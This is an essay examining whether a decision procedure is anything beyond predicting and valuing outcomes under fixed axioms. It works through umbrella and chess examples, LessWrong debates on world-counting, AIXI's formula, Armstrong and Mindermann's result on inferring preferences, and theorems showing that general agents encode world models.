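# Is a decision procedure anything more than predicting outcomes under a set of axioms?

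## What is claimed, and the parts of a choice

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices fit together with its beliefs and desires. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, such as a person. Thoma's *Decision Theory* traces the idea of maximising an expected value back to letters that Fermat and Pascal exchanged about gambling in 1654. Economists, psychologists and philosophers now use theories that developed from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the standard view is that an agent's beliefs and desires completely determine what it does on any given occasion, though not everyone accepts this.

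If, as that view holds, beliefs about where each act would lead and a valuation of the results already settle the act, then choosing may be nothing more than predicting outcomes and valuing them under fixed axioms. This is the reduction thesis. For example, a commuter wondering whether to take an umbrella has to work out what would happen with it and without it, and grade the results by principles she already holds. According to the thesis, she then has nothing left to decide.

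The thesis is hard to assess because "nothing over and above", "axioms" and "choosing" can each mean several things. It helps to first separate the parts of a single choice.

### Four parts

A choice, as decision theorists model it, has these parts:

- a set of options, the acts that the agent treats as open to it;
- an outcome model, which gives the probability of each outcome on the supposition that the agent takes a given option;
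- a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is by the agent's own lights;
- a selection rule, which takes the valued options and returns one of them.

The best-known selection rule is to take the option with the highest expected utility. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P_a(o) · u(o)

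Here a is an option, o runs over the possible outcomes, P_a(o) is the probability of o supposing that the agent takes a, and u(o) is the utility of o. (Philosophers disagree about what "supposing" should amount to, but carrying an umbrella has no bearing on the weather, so the disagreement can wait.)

Say the commuter gives rain a probability of 0.3, and that her utilities are these:

| | Rain (0.3) | Dry (0.7) | Expected utility |
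|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 7 | 8 | 7.7 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 7.0 |

The top row's expected utility is 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.7, and the bottom row's is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.0, so someone maximising expected utility would take the umbrella.

Two people can agree on every probability and utility in the table and still choose differently, because they use different selection rules. If she takes the option with the best possible outcome, she leaves the umbrella at home, since a dry walk with free hands scores 10, the highest value in the table. She does the same if she plans only for the most likely weather. If she picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, she takes the umbrella, because the worst outcome with it scores 7 and the worst without it scores 0.

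Changing any of the other three parts can also change the act. If the chance of rain falls to 0.2, expected utility favours leaving the umbrella, by 8.0 to 7.8 (the two acts tie at a probability of 2/9). If instead getting soaked is less bad and rates a 4, leaving it wins by 8.2 to 7.7. And if she remembers a raincoat in the cupboard, worth 7 in the rain and 9 in the dry, the raincoat beats both at 8.4. The selection rule matters to the reduction thesis because it can change the act while the predictions and the values stay the same.

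A defender of the thesis could draw on how a utility such as 7 is measured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a method, due to Frank Ramsey and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, that uses gambles. An experimenter sets the worst outcome (soaked) at 0 and the best (dry, hands free) at 10, then offers the commuter a gamble between the two and adjusts the odds until she doesn't care whether she gets the gamble or a rainy walk under an umbrella. If that happens when the gamble gives a 70% chance of the best outcome, the rainy walk has utility 7. But this only works on someone who already rates gambles by their expected utility. A commuter who always goes for the best possible outcome would take the gamble at any odds above zero, so the method would yield no number for her.

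Whether the selection rule is a separate part of a choice depends on what utility is. Thoma distinguishes realists, who think utility measures something psychological such as strength of desire, from constructivists, who think the numbers are just a convenient way of writing down preferences that obey certain conditions. The umbrella example requires realism, because only then can two people have the same utilities but different rules. That seems like a fair assumption in everyday cases, since people can agree about how nasty it is to get soaked and still disagree about taking chances. For a constructivist, the rule is built into the conditions on preference and can't be swapped out separately. How much those conditions can establish depends on theorems that derive the expected utility rule from them.

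### The ideal chess player

Some people state the thesis much more bluntly. The thread *LINK*, on the forum LessWrong, started from a press interview in which the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that, in some ways, intelligence is all about prediction. One commenter dropped the "in some ways" and argued that solving an equation is predicting its solution, picking a good method is predicting which method will be best, and an ideal chess player simply predicts the optimal move. The commenter suggested that an ideal predictor of the best next move would be the strongest possible chess player.

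It would. But this is much less informative than it sounds, because "best" already contains a utility and a selection rule.

A player in the last round of a tournament is choosing between two moves. The sharp move wins with probability 0.6 and loses with probability 0.4, while the quiet move always draws. Under the usual scoring (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss), the sharp move is better because its expected score is 0.6, against 0.5 for the quiet move. If a draw is enough to take first prize, it is worth as much to this player as a win, and the quiet move is better, by 1 to 0.6. The value of a draw has changed, but the board and the predictions about what follows each move are the same. A player who refuses on principle to risk a loss uses a different selection rule and will take the quiet move even under the usual scoring.

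An *ideal* chess player has no use for probabilities. Chess is finite and hides nothing, so against flawless opposition every position is a win, a draw or a loss, and the best move is a fact that one could predict like any other. But establishing that fact requires applying a selection rule repeatedly. One starts from the finished games and works backwards, assuming that the player always picks the move with the highest value for the player and the opponent always picks the move with the lowest. The ideal predictor is therefore predicting the output of a decision procedure.

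The other people in the thread raised two objections. One was that learning to predict optimal moves requires examples of them, which may not exist, and that a player who only predicts what a master would do will never play better than the master. That is a reasonable objection to imitation, but it doesn't apply to the *ideal* predictor, which gets the optimal move right by stipulation.

The more useful reply defined a predictor as something that has observed a process up to time t and estimates its value at t+1. It defined a decision maker as something that has a utility function over the possible outcomes from t+1 onwards and finds the choice at t+1 that maximises it. The commenter described this as a contrast between caring about the past and present and caring about the future, which seems wrong, since a weather forecast is also about the future. But the definitions do differ, because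 only the decision maker's task takes a utility function as an input. The standards of success differ too, since a forecast is correct if it matches what happens, and a choice is correct if no other option scores higher. The first commenter answered that the player "predicts the best decision", but this doesn't remove the difference, because "best" still depends on the utility function.

The most careful version of the thesis in the thread came from a sceptic, who argued at length that prediction, as machine learning researchers understand it, can't answer causal questions, such as whether a drug is killing patients or saving them. But the sceptic thought the difficulty lay entirely in the modelling. Once that was solved, the only remaining step would be to "integrate over the utility", that is, to take the probability-weighted average utility.

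This is close to the reduction thesis proper, because it includes valuing as well as predicting, but it stops one step short of an act. Averaging over the commuter's utilities gives two numbers, 7.7 and 7.0, and somebody or something still has to choose the option with the larger one. Another participant made a related point, that AIXI is not the same thing as its predictor. AIXI is a theoretical agent that joins an idealised universal predictor to a rule for picking the action with the highest expected reward. The extra step is tiny, and a defender of the thesis can say that it is too trivial to deserve a name, or that "take the largest" was one of the fixed axioms from the start.

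### Which axioms, and nothing more of what kind

Whether that second defence works depends on what "axiom" means, and people who talk about choosing "under axioms" use the word in two unrelated senses.

Preference axioms are conditions on an agent's rankings. Nearly every version of the theory includes completeness and transitivity. Completeness requires that for any two options, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. Transitivity requires that if she ranks the raincoat at least as high as the umbrella, and the umbrella at least as high as going without, then she ranks the raincoat at least as high as going without. World axioms are premises about the world, and sometimes about the agent, from which one can deduce outcomes. Examples are that rain soaks anyone without cover, or that the forecast is right nine times in ten. The sceptic in the LessWrong thread meant world axioms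 when insisting that causal conclusions require causal assumptions among the inputs.

Neither sort can replace the other. A commuter whose rankings are complete and transitive can still have absurd beliefs about the weather, and no amount of knowledge about the weather implies that being dry is better than being wet.

This matters because different arguments for the thesis rely on different axioms. Someone who argues that coherence already fixes what a rational agent will do, leaving nothing to decide, needs preference axioms. Someone who imagines an agent that proves which act it will perform, from a full description of the world and of its own workings, needs world axioms. Conflating the two hides the fact that the right act does not follow from the world axioms alone. In the umbrella case, the world axioms imply that leaving the umbrella at home brings a soaking with probability 0.3, but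 choosing an act also requires a ranking and a rule.

"Nothing over and above" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the agent has no extra component for deciding, separate from whatever does the predicting and valuing. It could mean that there is no extra concept, so that anyone who understands "predict" and "value" already understands "choose". Or it could mean that there is no extra norm, so that once an agent's predictions are well founded and its values are in order, there is no further way for it to choose well or badly.

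The claim about components and the claim about concepts could each be true without the other. If anatomists searched the brain and found no separate circuit for picking an option, that would support the claim about components. It would have no bearing on the claim about concepts, because one mechanism can do two different jobs, as a hinge both holds a door up and lets it turn. Conversely, a brain could have a dedicated picking circuit even if the only way to criticise its work were to criticise the predictions and values that went into it.

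To test the claim about norms, suppose the commuter calculates an expected utility of 7.7 for taking the umbrella and 7.0 for leaving it. She agrees that these figures capture everything she cares about and accepts that she should go by expected utility, but she leaves the umbrella behind anyway. She seems to have made a mistake, though not about the weather or how bad it is to get wet. If this is a mistake, then there is a norm on selection.

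A defender of the thesis can deny that the case is possible. Some economists hold that a person's preferences are just the pattern in her choices, and on that view leaving the umbrella shows that she preferred to leave it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat preference as a kind of judgment that explains choice. Thoma gives as one reason that the economists' definition rules out choosing against one's own preferences. People seem to do that fairly often, so ruling it out by definition looks like a poor way to win the argument about norms.

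### Standards, procedures and uses

Suppose the commuter never calculates anything. She grabs the umbrella on grey mornings out of habit, and on those mornings grabbing it happens to have the highest expected utility. Whether she is a counterexample to the reduction thesis depends on whether the thesis is about the standard that makes a choice right or the procedure by which someone arrives at it.

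Moral philosophers worked out this distinction while arguing about utilitarianism. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, answered critics who rejected the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative would do more good, because they thought nobody could use it. If you stop to compare the consequences of rescuing a drowning man with those of leaving him, you have in effect left him. Bales replied that this is an objection to the procedure of estimating and comparing consequences, and that an account of what makes acts right doesn't commit anyone to that procedure. Bales (1973), in *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?*, the Polish translation of the paper, gives an analogy. Someone in a burning building who sat down to compute whether a jump would kill her would die in the fire, but nobody concludes from this that Newton's laws are no help in coping with the world. A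 true account of rightness can still help us see what to look for and check whether our rules of thumb are any good.

Railton (1984) named the two positions. Subjective consequentialism is the view that whenever you face a choice, you should try to determine which available act would most promote the good, and then try to do it. Objective consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one that would in fact most promote the good, however you come to perform it. His "sophisticated consequentialist" has a standing commitment to meeting the objective standard but no special attachment to any way of deciding. She has good reason to train herself to act quickly in emergencies, and she won't deliberate about which shoelace to tie first.

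Thoma makes the same point about rationality that Bales and Railton made about morality. An act can be rational by the standard of expected utility even if the agent never applied the theory. Expected utility could even be the correct standard but a bad guide for making decisions, if most people estimate expected utilities poorly and do better with simple heuristics.

Railton's objective standard concerns what would actually happen, so it involves no prediction. If the day stays dry, the commuter who took her umbrella got 8 when she could have had 10, and by that standard she chose wrongly, even though her expected utility was higher. The reduction thesis, that choosing is predicting and valuing, must therefore mean either that expected utility (or something like it) is the standard, or that people really do reach their acts by predicting and valuing. Habits and emergencies are compatible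 with the first claim, but they are a serious problem for the second unless one stretches "predicting" to cover any habit that past results have shaped.

One might also want a theory of choice to explain what people do. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez separates three uses of such a theory in his book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, which Buchak (2009) reviewed under the same title. The commuter can use the theory to guide her choice. A friend can use it to assess whether she chose rationally. A neighbour who sees her carrying an umbrella under a clear sky can use it to explain her behaviour, by working out what she must believe and want. The neighbour's success would not show that the commuter calculated anything. Thoma's requirement is that agents should maximise expected utility "or act as if they did", and this kind of explanation may only ever support the claim that they act as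 if they did.

Bermúdez argues that no single version of the theory can serve all three uses. One of his examples is a study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people imagine a disease that threatens 600 lives. They tend to prefer saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. But they also tend to prefer a one-third chance that nobody dies to 400 certain deaths. The two choices differ only in wording. Bermúdez thinks we should count "200 saved" and "400 lost" as one outcome when we assess these people, but that we have to count them as two when we explain their choices, because the wording affected what they chose.

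He also argues that the uses can't be separated, because a theory has authority over our choices only if we can deliberate with it, and he concludes that decision theory can't properly serve any of them. Buchak finds the incompatibility claim mostly convincing, but not the claim that the uses are inseparable. She points out that when we assess someone, we also assess things the person isn't in a position to deliberate about, such as how she divided up the outcomes before weighing them. So a theory could be a good standard without being much use as a guide. If Buchak is right, the reduction thesis could hold for one use of decision theory and fail for another. An account of choice as prediction plus valuation might sort good choices from bad ones well and still be a poor description of how the commuter decided.

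## The argument from Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the principle that, when two explanations fit the facts equally well, we should prefer the one that assumes less. It provides the simplest defence of the reduction thesis. Once a neighbour knows that the commuter expects rain and hates getting soaked, he seems able to explain why she took her umbrella without also assuming that she *decided* to take it.

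The argument doesn't seem to have a canonical statement, but a reconstruction could go like this:

1. An agent's predictions and values explain every choice it makes.
2. We should drop anything that explains nothing further.
3. So there is no decision mechanism.

The second premise is the razor itself. Strictly, it only justifies giving up belief in unnecessary things, which is weaker than concluding that they don't exist, but the first premise is the bigger problem. As the umbrella case showed, two commuters who agree on every probability and utility can still act differently if their selection rules differ. A defender can reply that the selection rule is part of how the commuters value things. That saves the premise, but the conclusion then rules out only what was supposed to exist beyond the selection rule, not the rule itself.

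### Counting worlds

*Decisions are not about changing the world*, a LessWrong post by shminux (2018), comes closest to stating the argument in full. It starts from the claim that physics gives no support to "metaphysical free will", a magical ability to change the world just by deciding to. In shminux's view, when we seem to make a choice, we are finding out which of several possible worlds is the actual one. The post compares us to passengers in a car who keep updating a map of the landscape ahead. The predictor in our heads is often right, and we experience its predictions as choices.

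For practical purposes, shminux recommends listing each possible world with its probability and utility, then seeing which acts go with the better worlds. Other decision theories also require working out what causes what, and what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. shminux dismisses these questions as "hypothetical epicycles". Epicycles were the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to the planets' orbits to make an Earth-centred model fit. The objection is an appeal to Occam's razor because it claims that the list gives the same answers with fewer parts.

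The post's first example is a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. An agent and her twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. They know that they reason in the same way. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the twins reason identically, a world in which one cooperates and the other defects is as impossible as a world where 1 = 2. Either both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each, or both defect and get $1,000 each. The usual argument for defecting, that it pays $1,000 more whatever the other twin does, relies on the impossible worlds. The problem also stipulates that the two decisions are causally independent, which shminux calls "meaningless verbal fluff".

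This treatment of the case is attractive, but its conclusion depends entirely on striking out the two cells. Suppose instead that the twin matches the agent with probability p. If the agent treats her own act as evidence about her twin's, cooperating is worth 1,000,000p and defecting is worth 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p), so cooperating is better whenever p is above 0.5005. If she thinks her act can't affect her twin's, and so gives the twin's cooperation the same probability whatever she does, defecting is better by $1,000 whatever p is. Both ways of reasoning use the same four worlds and the same utilities. They differ in the probabilities they use for each act, which a list of worlds doesn't determine.

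Another of the post's examples, the absent-minded driver, shows a different gap. The driver's road has two junctions that he can't tell apart, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving the road at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. According to shminux, there are three possible worlds, and we learn which one is actual by watching the driver. That is true, but it doesn't help the driver decide what to do, because he can't simply choose the world worth 4. If he always leaves, he gets 0, and if he always drives on, he gets 1. If he drives on with probability q at each junction, his expected payoff is 4q(1 − q) + q², which is highest, at 4/3, when q is 2/3. To find this plan, he has to compare plans and pick the best one, and the list of three worlds doesn't include any plans.

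### Who makes the list?

Several commenters raised versions of this worry. One asked how an agent is supposed to construct the worlds. In the twin problem, the problem's author supplies them. But an agent working from a complete description of itself would have to construct a world where it cooperates and another where it defects, although its workings are consistent with only one of them. The same commenter asked about worlds where the thousandth digit of pi is 2, which it isn't.

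In reply, shminux said that possible worlds are in the observer's head, and that both digits stay possible until somebody looks the answer up. This seems fine for expressing uncertainty about the digit, but it is less helpful for reasoning about what would happen in the impossible world, because the answer can depend on the order of the steps. In a world where 1 + 1 = 3, one line of reasoning gives 2 = 3. Another rewrites 2 as (1 + 1 − 1) + (1 + 1 − 1), which becomes (3 − 1) + (3 − 1), or 4. The commenter claimed only that nobody had yet specified how to do the enumeration, not that the problem was insoluble.

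The same person then proposed a game. Two players each pick 0 or 1, and we can call their picks x1 and x2. Player 1 gets 9·x2 − x1, and player 2 gets 10·x1 − x2. The payoffs are:

| | Player 2 picks 0 | Player 2 picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks 0 | 0, 0 | 9, −1 |
| Player 1 picks 1 | −1, 10 | 8, 9 |

The payoffs are deliberately lopsided so that the players can't reason as identical twins would. Suppose both players decide by enumerating worlds. To work out what happens if she picks 0, player 1 has to predict what player 2 will do. But player 2 is using the same method, so he has to predict what player 1 will do. Each enumeration has to contain the other, so neither finishes.

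In response, shminux said that enumerating the worlds doesn't require simulating anybody. There are just four, and we can attach probabilities to them once we learn more about the players. According to shminux, one of the possible pairs of strategies will be a Nash equilibrium (a pair in which neither player gains by changing alone), and there each player is indifferent to what the other does. The claim about indifference is wrong for this game. Picking 1 lowers a player's payoff by 1 whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to pick 0. They then get nothing, when they could have had 8 and 9, and each would much prefer the other to pick 1. Shminux also missed the objection. Anyone can write down the four payoffs, but the probabilities depend on how the players decide, which is what the regress was about.

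When pressed on this, shminux answered, "I am not proposing a decision theory", and said that the post was only an observation of which possible worlds have what utility for a given observer. The commenter accepted this and concluded that the two of them were interested in different problems.

The reply is consistent, but accepting it means giving up the razor argument. If world counting doesn't recommend any act, it isn't a simpler alternative to the theories that do, and it can't be used to show that their extra parts are unnecessary. The post also reads partly as advice. It claims that this way of thinking "lets us make better decisions", and it suggests that the twins would probably be smart enough to cooperate after reading it. Another commenter remarked that something can be a decision theory even if you don't call it one. If we take the post as advice, it gives us a selection rule,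 which is to pick the act with the highest probability-weighted utility.

Another commenter objected that if being made of particles that obey physical laws means that agents don't really do things, it also means that there are no cars or jumbo jets. Shminux replied that the right question is whether something is "usefully modeled as" a car. But, as someone else pointed out, people who say that agents exist may mean only that some systems are usefully modelled as agents.

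By the end of the discussion, shminux was willing to treat decision theory as a higher-level description of the same facts, as thermodynamics is of the motion of molecules. But shminux still denied that more than one choice could be open from the same physical state. That is a claim about free will, and it doesn't threaten a selection rule, since a deterministic machine can follow the rule "take the option with the highest expected utility".

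### Physics plus a way of varying it

In a 2011 exchange on LessWrong, one participant claimed that you can get from physics to a complete table of acts and their results by adding only a way to vary parts of your model of the universe. You change the part of the model that represents your act, run the physics forward and read off the result. If that is right, every step before valuing the results is ordinary science.

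Another participant objected that a mechanism for varying elements already *is* a decision theory. Changing the act alone, cut off from its usual causes, gives one theory, and changing everything in the world that runs the same computation gives another. The two theories disagree about the twins, even though the laws of physics are the same in each case. If only the agent's own act changes, the two cells in which the twins differ come back and defecting wins, but if both twins change at once, only the two matching cells remain and cooperating wins.

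The first participant replied that a complete map from states to outcomes is only a solid understanding of physics, and that a decision theory picks out which variations to consider and compare. The other asked what use such a map would be without a way of picking, since it would include every history of the world, possible or not. The first answered, "That is my point." A further comment was that the map shows the options you would have if you were God, rather than the options you have.

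They ended up agreeing that they had been arguing about definitions. But both thought that physics doesn't yield a choice unless something else selects which variations of it matter, and this counts against the razor argument. They disagreed only about whether to count that selection as part of the modelling.

### Simplicity inside AIXI

These discussions use the razor informally. It has a formal version in the theoretical agent AIXI, so there we can check what simplicity settles and what it doesn't. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. In each cycle k, up to a last cycle m, AIXI takes an action a_k and receives an observation o_k and a reward r_k. It chooses by this rule:

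a_k := arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here q is a program that might be generating AIXI's environment, ℓ(q) is its length in bits, and U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The pieces line up with the parts of a choice:

| Piece of the formula | What it does | Part of a choice |
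|---|---|---|
| The possible values of a_k | Lists the available actions | Options |
| The last sum, with 2^(−ℓ(q)) | Weights every environment that fits the history, halving the weight for each extra bit | Outcome model |
| r_k + … + r_m | Adds up future rewards | Utility |
| Σ over o and r | Averages over what might happen | Expected utility |
| max and arg max | Keep the best action at each step | Selection rule |

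Simplicity affects AIXI's choice only through the last sum. Suppose AIXI is in its final cycle and only two programs fit its history, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter one gets eight times the weight, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. Going left gives a reward of 1 if the shorter program is true and 0 otherwise. Going right gives a reward of 10 if the longer program is true and 0 otherwise. The expected rewards are 8/9 for left and 10/9 for right, so AIXI goes right, even though left is better under the simpler hypothesis. The razor fixed the probabilities, but the choice also depended on the rewards and the instruction to maximise.

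An agent with "min" in place of "max" would have gone left, even with the same predictor and the same rewards. Its formula is exactly as short, so the simplicity weighting doesn't explain why AIXI goes right.

The division is even clearer in the way AIXI was built. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, begins with an agent that already knows the true probabilities of its environment. It has no need of the razor, and it still has to maximise. He then replaces the known probabilities with the simplicity-weighted ones and leaves the maximising as it was. He even mentions a convention for ties, which is to take whichever policy comes first in dictionary order. More recently, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the weighted mixture of environments as a "world model" that AIXI uses for planning, which keeps the two jobs apart. (There are also versions that predict their own acts,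 such as the Self-AIXI agent in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025).)

The regress in the two-player game has a counterpart here. AIXI considers only environments that a program can approximate from below. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that an environment containing another AIXI isn't one of them. An agent can therefore apply Occam's razor perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and still leave out the true environment when it contains another agent like itself.

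AIXI shows that predicting with Occam's razor and selecting an action can be separate, but not that they must be, since Hutter designed them as separate parts. A defender of the reduction thesis might instead start from behaviour and look for the simplest account of what an agent does.

### One policy, many planners

That approach also has a problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who knows how a person's environment works and knows her policy, meaning what she does in every situation. The observer wants to split the policy into a reward function, which scores acts in situations, and a planner, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if the planner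 returns that policy when given that reward function.

Say the commuter takes her umbrella on grey mornings and leaves it at home on clear ones. The natural account is that she dislikes getting wet, mildly dislikes carrying things, and is fairly good at getting what she wants. But these pairs fit just as well:

- A planner that returns this policy whatever the rewards are, with a reward of zero for everything.
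- A planner that always takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for exactly what she does and 0 for anything else.
- A planner that always takes the *lowest* immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for exactly what she does and 0 for anything else.

Any reward function fits her behavior if we choose a suitable planner. Watching her for longer won't help, since the observer already knows everything she would do. Occam's razor ought to break this sort of tie.

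Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair gives us the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three odd pairs takes only a few more lines of code than the policy, so all three are close to this minimum. If we flip the signs of both the planner and the reward function in the natural account, we get a woman who loves getting soaked but is very bad at making it happen. That account fits as well as the natural one and is about as simple.

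These results require a reasonable programming language, one in which those extra lines really are few. Someone could rig a language so that the natural account had the one-character code "0" and every other account had an enormously long code. There is no agreed way to rule out such languages, and AIXI's simplicity weights depend on the choice of machine in the same way.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the natural account is *more* complex than the odd ones. A full account of a person's biases would have to include how strong each one is. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, both between cultures and within them, so any particular account contains a lot of information that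 isn't in the policy. This sounds plausible, but even if the natural account and its mirror image are only equally complex, Occam's razor can't choose between them.

In the first of the odd pairs, there are no values and the planner determines all the behaviour. In the second, the reward function determines nearly all of it, and the planner just picks the action with the highest reward. The razor argument works only if something like the second pair is simpler than the first. They are about equally simple, so simplicity can't show where valuing ends and deciding begins. Armstrong and Mindermann think that to choose between them we need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that we can't get these from observation alone. They think people share assumptions of this kind, because we so often agree about when somebody is being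 irrational.

A defender of the razor argument has two replies. The first is that evidence from inside the commuter's head, and not just her behaviour, might favour one pair. It might, but anatomical evidence would then settle the question, and the razor argument was supposed to work from the fact that predictions and values explain her choices. The second is that the framework assumes every agent has a planner, so it can hardly refute someone who denies that planners exist. That is fair. The result doesn't prove that decision mechanisms exist, only that simplicity can't rule them out.

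### Does the predictor survive?

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows how the environment works, and they don't consider what the agent predicts. A sceptic might apply Occam's razor to the agent's predictions too, and suggest that the agent may just have good habits and no model of the world.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that this account is incomplete for a wide class of agents. These agents take in a goal and a history, return an action, and succeed at a varied set of goals at a rate not too far below the best possible. The proof assumes nothing about what is inside the agent. It shows how to work out the environment's transition probabilities (the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action) from the policy alone.

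The method is to give the agent either-or goals and watch which way it goes. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.3 each time a robot pushes it. We ask the robot to push ten times, and to start by turning left if it is going for "opens at most k times" or right if it is going for "opens more than k times". The chance of at most two openings is 0.38, so when k is 2 a good agent turns right. The chance of at most three is 0.65, so when k is 3 it turns left. The switch tells us that the door opens about three times in ten. Longer goals give finer estimates, with an error of at most

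√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P is the true probability, n is the greatest number of sub-goals in a goal the agent can handle, and δ is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible. For the door, with n = 101, the error is at most 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one that may succeed only half as often.

Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still shrank at the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act partly at random. An agent that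 acts partly at random must still learn how its environment works, provided its shortfall δ is below one half.

This is good evidence that the razor shouldn't remove the predictor, at least for agents that can pursue long and varied goals. But Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table that gave the right action for every goal and history would encode one too, though nobody would call looking up an entry predicting. They also prove that agents that are optimal only for goals they must reach in a single step needn't encode anything about the transition probabilities. So the theorem doesn't support the idea that every choice, even a simple one, involves prediction.

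Richens and colleagues describe the goal, the environment and the policy as three things of which any two determine the third. Planning derives a policy from a goal and an environment, and their own method derives the environment from a policy and a goal. The inference from the robot's turn to the door's probability works only because the robot reliably goes for the likelier outcome, so the assumption of near-optimal success serves as a selection rule. The absence of a decision mechanism from the list therefore gives the reduction thesis less support than it seems to.

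Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, put the selection rule in explicitly. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to its own model, and that the model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the setting where we have observed it. Even so, we may not be able to tell what it will do somewhere new. In their example, an artificial system chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. Two different causal models fit everything in the data. In both, Treatment 0 works 40% of the time and Treatment 1 works 60% of the time. Then the patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. The two models now give these chances of a good outcome:

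| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An agent using the first model gives Treatment 1, and an agent using the second gives Treatment 0. Before the new drug, we couldn't have told from their behaviour which model each agent had. In other cases we can rule out some decisions, particularly if the blood pressure the drug produces was already common in the data. If we know only that the patients' blood pressure will change in some way, we can't rule out any decisions.

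The example also bears on the claim that counterfactuals are epicycles. The two models give identical lists of possible worlds when the worlds are described by treatment, blood pressure and outcome. Among patients who already had the blood pressure that the drug produces, Treatment 1 always works and Treatment 0 works half the time, so someone going by the list would recommend Treatment 1. If the second model is true, that recommendation halves the patients' chances. To choose correctly, we have to know what would happen if something set the blood pressure from outside, which is the sort of question that world counting was meant to avoid. shminux partly concedes this when discussing a lesion that causes both a love of smoking and cancer, treating the direction of causation as irrelevant but allowing that it might matter if someone could cure the lesion.

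### Applying the razor evenly

If we drop whatever explains nothing further, we should hold predictions and utilities to the same standard as the decision mechanism. If we only have to explain what the commuter has done so far, a list of situations and acts is enough, and that list leaves out predictions and utilities as well as the decision mechanism.

A defender of the reduction thesis would object that the list is useless as soon as anything changes. It doesn't cover a morning when the forecast improves or she finds a raincoat in the cupboard, whereas someone who knows her predictions and utilities can often work out what she will do. This is a good objection, but the same reasoning supports including the selection rule. The two commuters who agree on every number both carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.3. When it falls to 0.2, the one who maximises expected utility leaves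 hers at home and the one who plans for the worst case still takes his. Their predictions have changed in the same way and their utilities haven't changed, so a neighbour who leaves out the selection rule can't explain why they now act differently.

The defender could fold the rule into the utilities by saying that the cautious commuter must mind the rain more. We can describe him that way, but then "minding the rain" covers two separate facts, how bad he thinks it is to get wet and how he handles risk. The defender could also say that the rule needn't be mentioned because all rational agents use the same one. Even if they did, the rule would still be part of the explanation of what each of them does.

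The razor works better against a faculty of will that acts after the predictions, utilities and selection rule have picked out an option. If the rule already returns "take the umbrella" and the commuter takes it, there is nothing left for the will to explain. shminux wanted to get rid of this faculty most of all, and most decision theorists would be happy to drop it. The argument is harder to apply when the commuter leaves the umbrella behind against her own judgment, because something other than her predictions, her values and the rule she accepts has to explain that.

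## Whether the axioms make the choice

A defender of the reduction thesis can admit that the selection rule explains something and still deny that following it requires a further choice. On this view, people choose when they settle on their axioms, and everything afterwards is deduction. The commuter's axioms, predictions and values together imply that she should take the umbrella, much as the prices and quantities on a bill imply a total that nobody chooses.

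The argument needs preference axioms that are strong enough to imply a selection rule. Two theorems seem to provide them.

### From axioms to a rule

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) considered an agent who ranks lotteries, which yield outcomes with known probabilities. In the usual modern statement of their theorem, her ranking is complete and transitive and meets two more conditions:

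- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: she finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M if and only if she finds "L with probability p, otherwise N" at least as good as "M with probability p, otherwise N", for any lottery N and any p above zero.

According to the theorem, an agent's ranking meets all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that she finds L at least as good as M exactly when L's expected utility is at least as high as M's. The function is unique apart from its zero and unit, so if u works, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b.

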